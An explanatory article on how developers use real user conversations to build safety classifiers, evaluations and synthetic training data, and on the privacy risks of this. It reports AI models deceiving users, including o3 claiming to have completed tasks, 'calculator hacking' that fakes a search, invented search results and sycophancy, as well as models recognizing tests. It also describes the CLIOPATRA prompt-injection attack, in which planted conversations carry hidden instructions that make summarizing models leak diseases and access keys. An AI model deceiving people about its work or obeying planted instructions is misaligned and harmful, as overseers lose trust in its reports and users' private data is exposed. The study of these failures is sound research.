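In practice, a stricter threshold would lower the false-positive rate in the first column but also miss more violations. The right threshold depends on how the developer uses the flags. If a second classifier or a person reviews them, a large share of false flags may be acceptable. If each flag is used directly as a training label, a 1% false-positive rate means that 92% of the examples marked "violating" are wrong.

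Published enforcement figures don't show what share of flagged conversations were flagged by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. Successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of all bans, but many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. Bans also apply to accounts rather than individual conversations, and can have other grounds, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

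A false flag matters to the people concerned even if nobody acts on it. In the example, false flags put 99,900 harmless conversations into the collection that the developer keeps for longer and may train on. Correcting the label doesn't necessarily remove a conversation from that collection. The CV marked "not violating" would help teach the next classifier not to flag CVs, so the correction makes it more valuable as training data.

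### Personal details in the flagged set

Some harmless conversations are more likely to be falsely flagged than others. If Tamkin and colleagues are right that personal details cause the false flags on CVs, the flagged set will contain more of these details than ordinary traffic.

Suppose CVs and job applications make up 2% of the harmless conversations in the example, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, while its average false-positive rate is still 1%. It would flag 19,980 of the 199,800 CVs and applications. They would make up 20% of all false flags, ten times their share of harmless traffic. These rates are invented, but for any kind of document, its share of false flags equals its share of harmless traffic times its false-positive rate, divided by the average rate.

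Correctly flagged conversations can also contain personal details. A conversation about stalking someone will probably include the target's name or address, and the target never agreed to the assistant's terms.

Ordinary traffic already contains a lot of personal information. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector for personal information on a sample of about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with at most one per IP address. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from users who received free access in return for sharing their chats. The detector found personal information in over 70% of the users' queries, even though WildChat's curators had tried to remove it.

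The 70% figure probably overstates real disclosure. The detector counted the names of characters in stories and sometimes mistook pieces of code for web addresses. WildChat users may also be unusual, because people could use the service to keep sensitive or forbidden requests away from their own OpenAI accounts.

Personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Some of the code contained access keys for online services, which the detector mislabelled as bank account numbers. Someone who pastes in a network script to find a bug may hand over a working password. Security-related programming is also one of the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers flagged too often.

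Mireshghallah and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for sensitive subjects that a detector for names and numbers would miss, such as drug use or sexual preferences. It found them in almost 15% of queries. Masking personal information before training, as Markov and colleagues did, could remove the phone number from the CV but would probably leave the mention of a medical gap in her employment.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic data

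A developer can avoid much of this exposure by training on invented conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built this way for Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless.

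A model without the usual safety training writes queries for each item on the lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and paraphrase the texts to make them more varied, and use a model to write more examples of attempted misuse. They also add a pool of harmless text to reduce false positives. They collected data for this pool from outside contractors and did not use production data.

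This seems to contradict Markov and colleagues, whose classifier got worse when they added large amounts of synthetic text, but the two projects differ. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3. Weapons-related requests are also a narrower subject than hate or violence, and real examples are presumably so rare that a developer could hardly collect enough. Markov and colleagues also found synthetic examples helpful for getting started and for the rarest categories.

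Synthetic data can also correct the mistake on the CV without using anyone's CV. A model can write thousands of invented CVs for the developer to label as harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a dataset of 1.26 million records, of which 47.9% are harmless examples written to fall just outside a forbidden category. Another 17.2% are ordinary harmless texts, and the remaining 35.0% are harmful. But the developer has to know which harmless subjects the classifier wrongly flags, and often learns this by monitoring real conversations.

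Developers also use real conversations to test whether a classifier flags too much. An early version of the classifier that Sharma and colleagues built would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They chose thresholds for an improved version with the help of WildChat and another public dataset, then tested it on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

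A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to test a much stricter classifier, because at a flag rate of 0.05% it would contain only two or three flags. Cunningham and colleagues, who also trained on synthetic data, therefore tested their final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real conversations without affecting what users see. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

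A public dataset can't fully replace this kind of test. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was about 1.4 times the production rate for the first system and 2.6 times for the second, perhaps because WildChat users made more borderline requests.

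Even at a flag rate of 0.05%, most flags can be false. A batch of 10 million queries would produce 5,000 flags. If one query in 100,000 sought help with such weapons, the batch would contain only 100 violations, so at least 98% of the flags would be false.

A developer can measure a refusal rate or set a threshold without training on the conversations. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data "more representative of production traffic" could yield better classifiers. To get such data, a developer could write more realistic synthetic examples or use the conversations themselves.

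## Building evaluations from real conversations

Developers can also use either invented or real conversations to test a new assistant. Invented prompts cover only the failures that someone thought to test for. OpenAI builds evaluations from production traffic by collecting difficult cases into a fixed test set and by replaying an ordinary sample of conversations with the new model. Neither method involves training on the conversations, but the results can still influence later training.

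### Fixed sets of difficult cases

Developers can use a monitor's scores to choose which conversations become test cases. For the GPT-4.5 system card, a published account of the model's tests and risks, OpenAI used WildChat, the public collection of conversations with its models. For each category of its moderation system, OpenAI selected the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest. A grading model then checked whether GPT-4.5's replies were unsafe. Like a training set made only of flagged conversations, this test set leaves out violations that the moderation system scored as harmless.

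By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were passing its standard safety test almost perfectly, so the scores no longer showed progress. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks, which consist of long conversations in several languages "representative of production data". That phrase could mean users' own conversations or imitations of them. Williams and colleagues more clearly describe the version that system cards call Challenging Prompts as production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave.

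Users' complaints can also supply test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had pointed out factual errors. Graders check whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. If the applicant had complained that the assistant misstated the qualifications for a hospital post, her conversation, including her CV, could have become a test case. OpenAI has also developed LASER, a method that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find useful cases more efficiently.

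Testing on cases that an older model got wrong makes a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each mishandle a different 100 of the same 100,000 conversations. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second never does, although they are equally reliable. Real models share many failures and answer differently from one run to the next, so the distortion is smaller in practice. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts had been designed to defeat those models.

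A set of difficult cases also can't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 produced hateful content in response to 11.7% of the Challenging Prompts for that category, but in only about 11 of every 100,000 replies to real users. The first rate is about a thousand times the second. OpenAI warns in its system cards that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

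### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI developed Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, to estimate how often a new model will show undesired behaviour in ordinary use. The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the reply for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and the share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same graders to real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

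Eleven of the 20 behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine include inventing search results, claiming to work in the background and presenting uncertain information as certain. A separate automated audit looks for misbehaviour that isn't on the list. In the applicant's conversation, a grader might check whether the new model invented a qualification or claimed to have made changes it hadn't.

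Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, so opting out of training also kept a person's conversations out of this evaluation. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' chats and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files, so the sample could have included the pasted CV but not an uploaded one.

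Software de-identified the conversations before any evaluation, and Williams and colleagues publish only overall rates and statistical comparisons. But they give no error rate for the de-identification, and an employment history can identify a person even without a name. The sample was random, so the mistaken flag on the CV would not have affected its chance of selection.

### How accurate the forecasts were

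The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore made both sets of forecasts without knowing the results, but the final set came too late to inform the release. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation.

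OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the GPT-5 models it studied were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour is 10 in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The table compares some forecasts with the results on Challenging Prompts. It gives the rates for the old model and then the new one, and the first two columns of figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Models and behaviour | Real traffic | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
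|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |

The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation's only miss was sexual content with GPT-5.2, which rose when both methods predicted a fall.

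The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the registered statistical test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can be sure which behaviours will change that much until after the release.

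The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and OpenAI's production systems, and estimate that a perfect copy of those systems would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They found that the automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which was found in hindsight.

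Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the probability that it never appears in N replies is

(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN)

OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a run of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be absent from 90% of million-conversation runs. OpenAI says that more computing power would improve coverage, but better coverage also requires more users' conversations. A developer who relies on this method also needs a continuing supply of new conversations, because Williams and colleagues found that rates can change considerably from week to week.

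### Whether models can recognize the test

One reason for OpenAI to use real conversations is that a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional evaluations, such as coding problems and mathematics exams. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

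This comparison was relatively easy for the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2. OpenAI later simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra for coding inside the company, and Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. The 9.6% isn't comparable to the classifier's 5.1% because it is a different measure. But the gap between simulated and original sessions suggests that a real opening isn't enough to make a test convincing.

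Coding agents are difficult to simulate because they run commands, edit files and contact other services, often hundreds of times in a session. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the result of each command. To make the results realistic, they gave this model:

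- the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With all the additional material, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

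The added realism reduces privacy. Replaying a chat requires only its text, but replaying a coding session in this way also requires the user's files and material from other people's sessions. Williams and colleagues say their description of de-identified data covers the ChatGPT experiments but not this one, so it isn't clear what, if anything, they removed from the employees' sessions. OpenAI has continued to use both kinds of data. Its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts from both ChatGPT traffic and internal traffic.

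### Whether private traffic is necessary

WildChat is public, so it can be used to test this. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5 models and compared the results with production rates. The estimates were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with a mean of 1.75 and a median of 1.5 for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

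*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined these results more closely and added two older models. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate in replayed WildChat conversations as in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. However, errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024 and contains few tasks of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

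Real conversations, even public ones, may be unnecessary for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in entirely synthetic conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both may be measuring general quality more than serious misalignment, and that GPT-5.4 may be lenient towards other OpenAI models.

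Private traffic seems most valuable for estimating exact rates and covering new uses of a model, while public or synthetic conversations are enough to find common failures and rank them roughly. OpenAI had to compare WildChat with private data to establish how well it works, but that comparison requires only the rates measured in production. A developer could therefore replay public conversations and check the forecasts against counts from its monitors, without building a test set from its users' text. Developers can also have a model write test items from cluster summaries.

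### From test results to the weights

Suppose a developer trains 16 versions of a model without using the test conversations, runs the test on each version and releases the best one. The test affects the released weights only by determining which of the 16 versions the developer picks. If D stands for all the test conversations and K for the number of the chosen version, then

I(D; K) ≤ log₂ 16 = 4 bits

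This limit applies to the whole test set, however many conversations it contains, and the applicant's phone number alone would take about 33 bits. Each further choice among 16 versions can add at most 4 bits, so ten rounds could transmit up to 40 bits. That is enough for a phone number in principle, but a score averaged over thousands of conversations barely depends on the digits in one of them.

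OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has already informed its deployment decisions. A decision about whether to release a model has two possible outcomes, so it passes at most 1 bit of information. Neither the announcement nor the paper describes using the simulation to choose among many versions, although developers could easily do so.

More information can pass from monitoring into training when developers write new training examples to fix a failure they have observed, and OpenAI has documented doing this. An earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks around situations where such deception had been especially common. It switched off tools or removed an image that the user's question referred to, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On a test with missing images, GPT-5 gave deceptive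 answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar response to failures during internal use of a model for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access.

How much a new example reveals depends on how closely its author follows the original conversation. The description "the image was missing" contains no information about any user. If a model invents a job to fill the gap in the applicant's CV, a developer could write a hundred fictional CVs that share only the gap with hers. A developer who copied her CV and changed the name would pass on nearly all of it. By the earlier estimate, even a 100-token description could carry up to 1,660 bits, so the 4-bit limit for choosing a model is no reason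 to think that new examples reveal little.

Developers can also use test scores in training. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them), OpenAI scored its replies to conversations "representative of production data" and used the scores as a reward. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in replies to free users, and 75% less common in replies to paying users. If the conversations used in training came from real users, their text affected the model's weights, because each adjustment is calculated from the conversation and the reply as well as the score. For example, if a user asked the model to edit a CV, the reply would repeat the applicant's name and phone number, and a high score would make a reply containing them more likely. This should mostly teach the model to copy details from a CV it has been given, which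 is less risky than learning to produce them without the CV.

The most direct route is to put the test conversations into a later training set. This could pass on everything in them, but none of the documents cited here describes a developer doing it. Developers have good reason not to, because a model trained on a test can do well on it without improving in general. OpenAI says it created some of its alignment tests for Astra only after training had finished, so those tests can't have influenced that model, though they could influence its successors.

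That reason no longer applies once a test is retired. OpenAI has already replaced one safety test because newer models had mastered it, and replayed conversations go out of date as people's use of ChatGPT changes. The users' settings wouldn't prevent reuse either, because everyone whose ChatGPT conversations Williams and colleagues replayed had allowed model improvement, which also permits training. OpenAI could also have separately selected some of the same conversations for training, and Williams and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two sets apart.

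## Turning model-written summaries into test items and training text

A developer who wants realistic material without reusing users' words can have a model write new text from summaries of user conversations. Anthropic has done this with output from its summarizing tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. How private the new text is depends on how much of a conversation the summary keeps and whether the model writing the text has other information about users.

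### From a conversation to a cluster summary

In the version of Clio that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the facets. One facet records the user's overall request, and Clio can use it to group similar conversations.

Software turns each of these facets into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

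Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its cluster. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret, because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the cluster summaries. It receives 50 facets sampled from the cluster and 50 nearby facets from outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. A model then sorts the clusters into broader categories. The process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a developer can easily afford to summarize traffic at scale.

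Most of the detail disappears when Clio moves from facets to clusters. In one example from WildChat, a user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches only when the top crews were online. The facet mentioned the crew, the ranked three-against-three matches and the name of the game, even though the instructions forbid proper nouns. The cluster was called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", a title that could apply to thousands of players.

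Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model that writes facets has instructions to leave out private information.
- Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that writes cluster summaries also has instructions to leave out private information.
- Another model audits the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster in which it finds private information.

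Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor that scored texts from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a text could identify an individual, 2 that it could identify a small group or a particular organization, and 3 that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as failures. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the facets failed. No cluster summary scored below 4.

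The 10% is much lower than the 70% that Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat with a broader detector. The auditor's scale measures whether a text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is, so a facet about an unnamed person's illness could get a good score.

The result for cluster summaries comes from a small sample. If each cluster held 100 conversations, as in Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 summaries. Finding no failures among 50 summaries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, since a sample that size would still contain no failures about 5% of the time at that rate (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

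### Fewer protections in safety runs

When Tamkin and colleagues use Clio to enforce Anthropic's rules, they leave out the minimum cluster size and the audit. A minimum size could hide the accounts the safety team is trying to find. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, these runs use a different version of the tool that lets authorized staff link results back to accounts.

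In a safety run, the instructions to the models that write the summaries are therefore the main protection within them. If 1.5% of facets contain identifying information, a run on 100,000 conversations would produce about 1,500 such facets. The share may be higher among flagged conversations. A cluster could also be very small. If the job applicant's conversation formed its own cluster, the cluster's summary would paraphrase her facet.

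Research and safety runs aren't completely separate, because Anthropic passes aggregated results to its Safeguards team when a research run turns up violations. Anthropic hasn't described using summaries from safety runs as training material. In the examples that follow, it calls the tool privacy-preserving, which suggests it used the research version, but it doesn't say which.

### Test items written from clusters

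In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of which tasks the model prefers. A language model wrote the test's 3,600 tasks, which were then filtered for realism. Of these, 3,170 (88%) were based on clusters of real usage from Clio. The other 430 cover unusual subjects, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own topic. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview two tasks at a time, asked it to complete the one it preferred, and converted the choices into Elo ratings like those of chess players.

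Some of the tasks include very specific details. In one, the owner of an 11-year-old dog wants help understanding abnormal liver and kidney values before calling the vet. In another, an employee at a drug company fears that reporting fraud could put about 340 colleagues out of work. Anthropic doesn't say which of its published examples came from Clio clusters. A summary of many conversations wouldn't normally include one dog's age, so the model probably invented these details. But a reviewer could tell whether a detail was invented or copied only by comparing the task with the summary or the original conversations.

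Anthropic also used Clio to design a test of the emotions Claude appears to express. It found negative emotion in 1.7% of Claude.ai conversations with existing models, and 97% of those conversations involved a failed task and criticism from the user. Smaller groups included abusive users, users attempting jailbreaks, and distressed users who rejected help. Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a persona and a situation and had it play the user in 30 conversations for each group.

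This second test may have used little more from real users than a category such as "distressed user who rejects help". Such a category reveals almost nothing about any one user, and the developer can learn from it what to test for, which is usually the main reason for looking at real traffic.

### Training scenarios written from patterns

Anthropic used the synthetic scenarios from its study of personal guidance to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore had reason to write scenarios in which an invented user argues with Claude.

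In tests, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Anthropic cautions that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data, because it changed many other things between the two models and had no comparison model trained without the scenarios.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic took the patterns of pushback from cluster summaries or from conversations that users had shared as feedback. The source matters less if the patterns were as general as the published examples, since "The user criticizes the first assessment" reveals nothing about a particular relationship. It would matter more if a pattern included the details of one couple's argument.

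Summaries can also introduce errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns outside researchers that Clio's descriptions tend to overstate problems, partly because its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Clio may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". If asked to find a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even when there is none worth mentioning.

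Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 facets, and 96% accurately reflected the conversation. Most of the errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the facet left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. But Anthropic points out that the original paper's accuracy figures apply to facets about a conversation's topic, not to those that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which a developer would want for finding faults to correct.

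A developer who writes training scenarios from such summaries could pass these distortions on to the next model. For example, if a summary described the applicant's request as "compiling personal details about an individual", a scenario based on it might train a model to treat CVs as suspicious. The training data would contain the mistake about her conversation even though it included none of her personal details.

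### What facets keep

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) provide the best evidence on how much personal information remains in a facet, in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of Clio from its published description and tested it on 100 medical conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from made-up patient profiles. Each profile had an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases.

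When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the facets, 49% of them kept the disease, 53% the gender, 22% the age and 27% the symptoms. A small Qwen model kept the disease in 73% of facets and symptoms in 92%, while a small Gemma model kept the age in only 2% but the gender in 53%. No attacker had interfered at this stage, so these figures show what the summarizing step lets through in normal operation.

These results don't contradict the 1.5% failure rate that Tamkin and colleagues reported. A facet that mentions a kidney infection in a young girl identifies nobody on its own. The disease was central to these conversations, so a facet without it would often have been a poor summary. The instructions' examples of what to omit include names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses, but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues respond that Tamkin and colleagues claim to protect privacy in a much broader sense.

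Even a harmless-looking facet can reveal private information to a reader who already knows other things about the person. For example, someone who knows a girl's age, some of her symptoms and that her father uses Claude might recognize her in the summary and learn her diagnosis.

### An attack on published summaries

Annamalai and colleagues turned this possibility into an attack. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out the target's disease. Suppose that Clio drops all clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker sends 49 conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. Clio then publishes a summary only if the target's conversation joins them and brings the cluster to 50. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals, to learn whether the target's conversation is in the cluster.

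The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the models that will process them, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions are meant to make the summary repeat the medical details. The attacker then searches the published summaries for the details they already know and looks for a disease name next to them.

Annamalai and colleagues mixed the invented conversations with 1,000 from WildChat and ran the attack once for each of the 100 targets. They compared four families of models, using a small model from each family to write facets and a large one to write cluster summaries. When the attack found no match, the attacker guessed the disease from the known details. Guessing alone was right for 22% of targets.

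| Model family | Target joined the planted cluster | Correct with a text search | Correct with a model reading the summaries | Text search found a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% | 17% |

The last column leaves out the guesses. With Claude, the text search found a match for only 17 of the 100 targets, but the disease it found was correct every time. Across all four families, only one match was wrong. An attacker using this version would therefore usually learn nothing, but could be very confident in any match.

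A second experiment used 100 requests to build an app, each containing a random 24-character access key. With Claude models, the attack recovered the complete key in 56 cases. In the other 44, the key was missing from the facet. Each key holds about 124 bits, far more than the average of 9 bits per conversation in a cluster of 100. The requests asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to be included in the facet.

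The attack becomes much less effective as the number of conversations grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up with the target's. Annamalai and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, they found a match for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

They report 100% precision for the largest test, but only two people were matched (2% of 100 targets), both to the right disease. Guessing from the known details had a precision of 53.2%, and at that rate two guesses would both be right 28% of the time. The consistent results in the smaller tests are better evidence that a match can be trusted.

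Annamalai and colleagues tested the automated audit separately, on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. The auditor rated none of them as a privacy violation and gave 57.7% the best possible score. Its reasoning was often that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor didn't help.

This also weakens the earlier test on 5,000 conversations, which relied on the same kind of auditor. Tamkin and colleagues found their auditor 98% accurate on 1,237 examples. They made the unsafe examples by adding fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, to harmless summaries. That is good evidence that the auditor recognizes obvious identifiers, but not that it notices when several ordinary facts together identify one person.

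### The Imperial College audit and planted conversations

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the research organization METR, had used Clio to run their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic has since published. Before sharing this data, Anthropic staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed less than 5% in each study.

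Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the data. The testers had two weeks, a description of the risks Anthropic wanted to rule out, and $1,000 of Claude credit. They failed to re-identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases particular to that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

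The Imperial College testers worked with finished summaries and couldn't plant conversations beforehand. Their result is good evidence about an outsider who only reads the published data, but they didn't test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*.

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would have to guess them, along with the research question. Enough of the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and grouped into the same cluster. Their summary would then have to pass the automated audit and human review.

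An example with invented traffic figures shows how much random sampling helps. Suppose Anthropic draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or 0.25%. The attacker would have to send about 19,600 conversations for 49 to be selected on average. The target's conversation would also have only a 0.25% chance of selection, which the attacker couldn't improve. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the chance of success against a chosen person would be about 1 in 20,000. Annamalai and colleagues always included the target's conversation in the data, so their success rates don't account for the chance that it isn't selected.

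The attacker also couldn't control exactly how many planted conversations were selected. If 50 or more were selected, the cluster would pass the minimum size even without the target. If many more were selected, the target's facet might not be among the 50 that the summarizing model reads. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker would have to spread the conversations over enough of them.

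Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside studies give more people the knowledge and the motive to attempt this. A researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's questions in advance. Anthropic's account of the pilot offers some support for this. METR needed conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model to compare usage, which would have helped anyone who knew the plan to guess the sample's dates. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own reports of abuse as evidence that malicious actors can already send very large numbers of conversations.

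Human review might not stop the attack either. In a disguised version, the summary appeared to be about a harmless writing task that mentioned the disease. With Claude models, this version found a match for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters for facets and summaries, as well as restrictions on access. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee like the one offered by URANIA, a research system similar to Clio.

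Anthropic's argument is convincing when an attack targets one particular person, at least while samples make up a small fraction of traffic. But in that case the protection comes mainly from the sampling and the volume of conversations. The experiments give little reason to rely on the models that write and audit the summaries.

### From summaries to training text

*CLIOPATRA* and the Imperial College audit both concern summaries that outsiders can read. If a developer writes training data from a summary without publishing either, outsiders have access only to the trained model. An attacker then can't search the summaries for a match, so the success rates in *CLIOPATRA* don't apply.

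The figures for facets do apply here, because they don't depend on an attacker or on publication. If a developer had used those 100 facets directly as seeds for training scenarios, about half would have named the patient's disease. Using single facets would also bypass the minimum cluster size and the audit of cluster summaries. Anthropic says its staff review every cluster as a safeguard for sharing data with outside researchers, but doesn't say whether they review clusters in the same way before using them to write tests or training scenarios.

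Someone who planted enough conversations might create a cluster about a subject of their choice, and a developer at the company who wrote scenarios from the clusters would then train a model on that subject. Anthropic discusses this kind of manipulation only as a way to skew a study's results.

There is a firm limit on what a scenario can reveal if the model that writes it has no source of information about the conversation except the summary. Let X be the conversation, S the summary and T the synthetic text. Then

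I(X; T) ≤ I(X; S)

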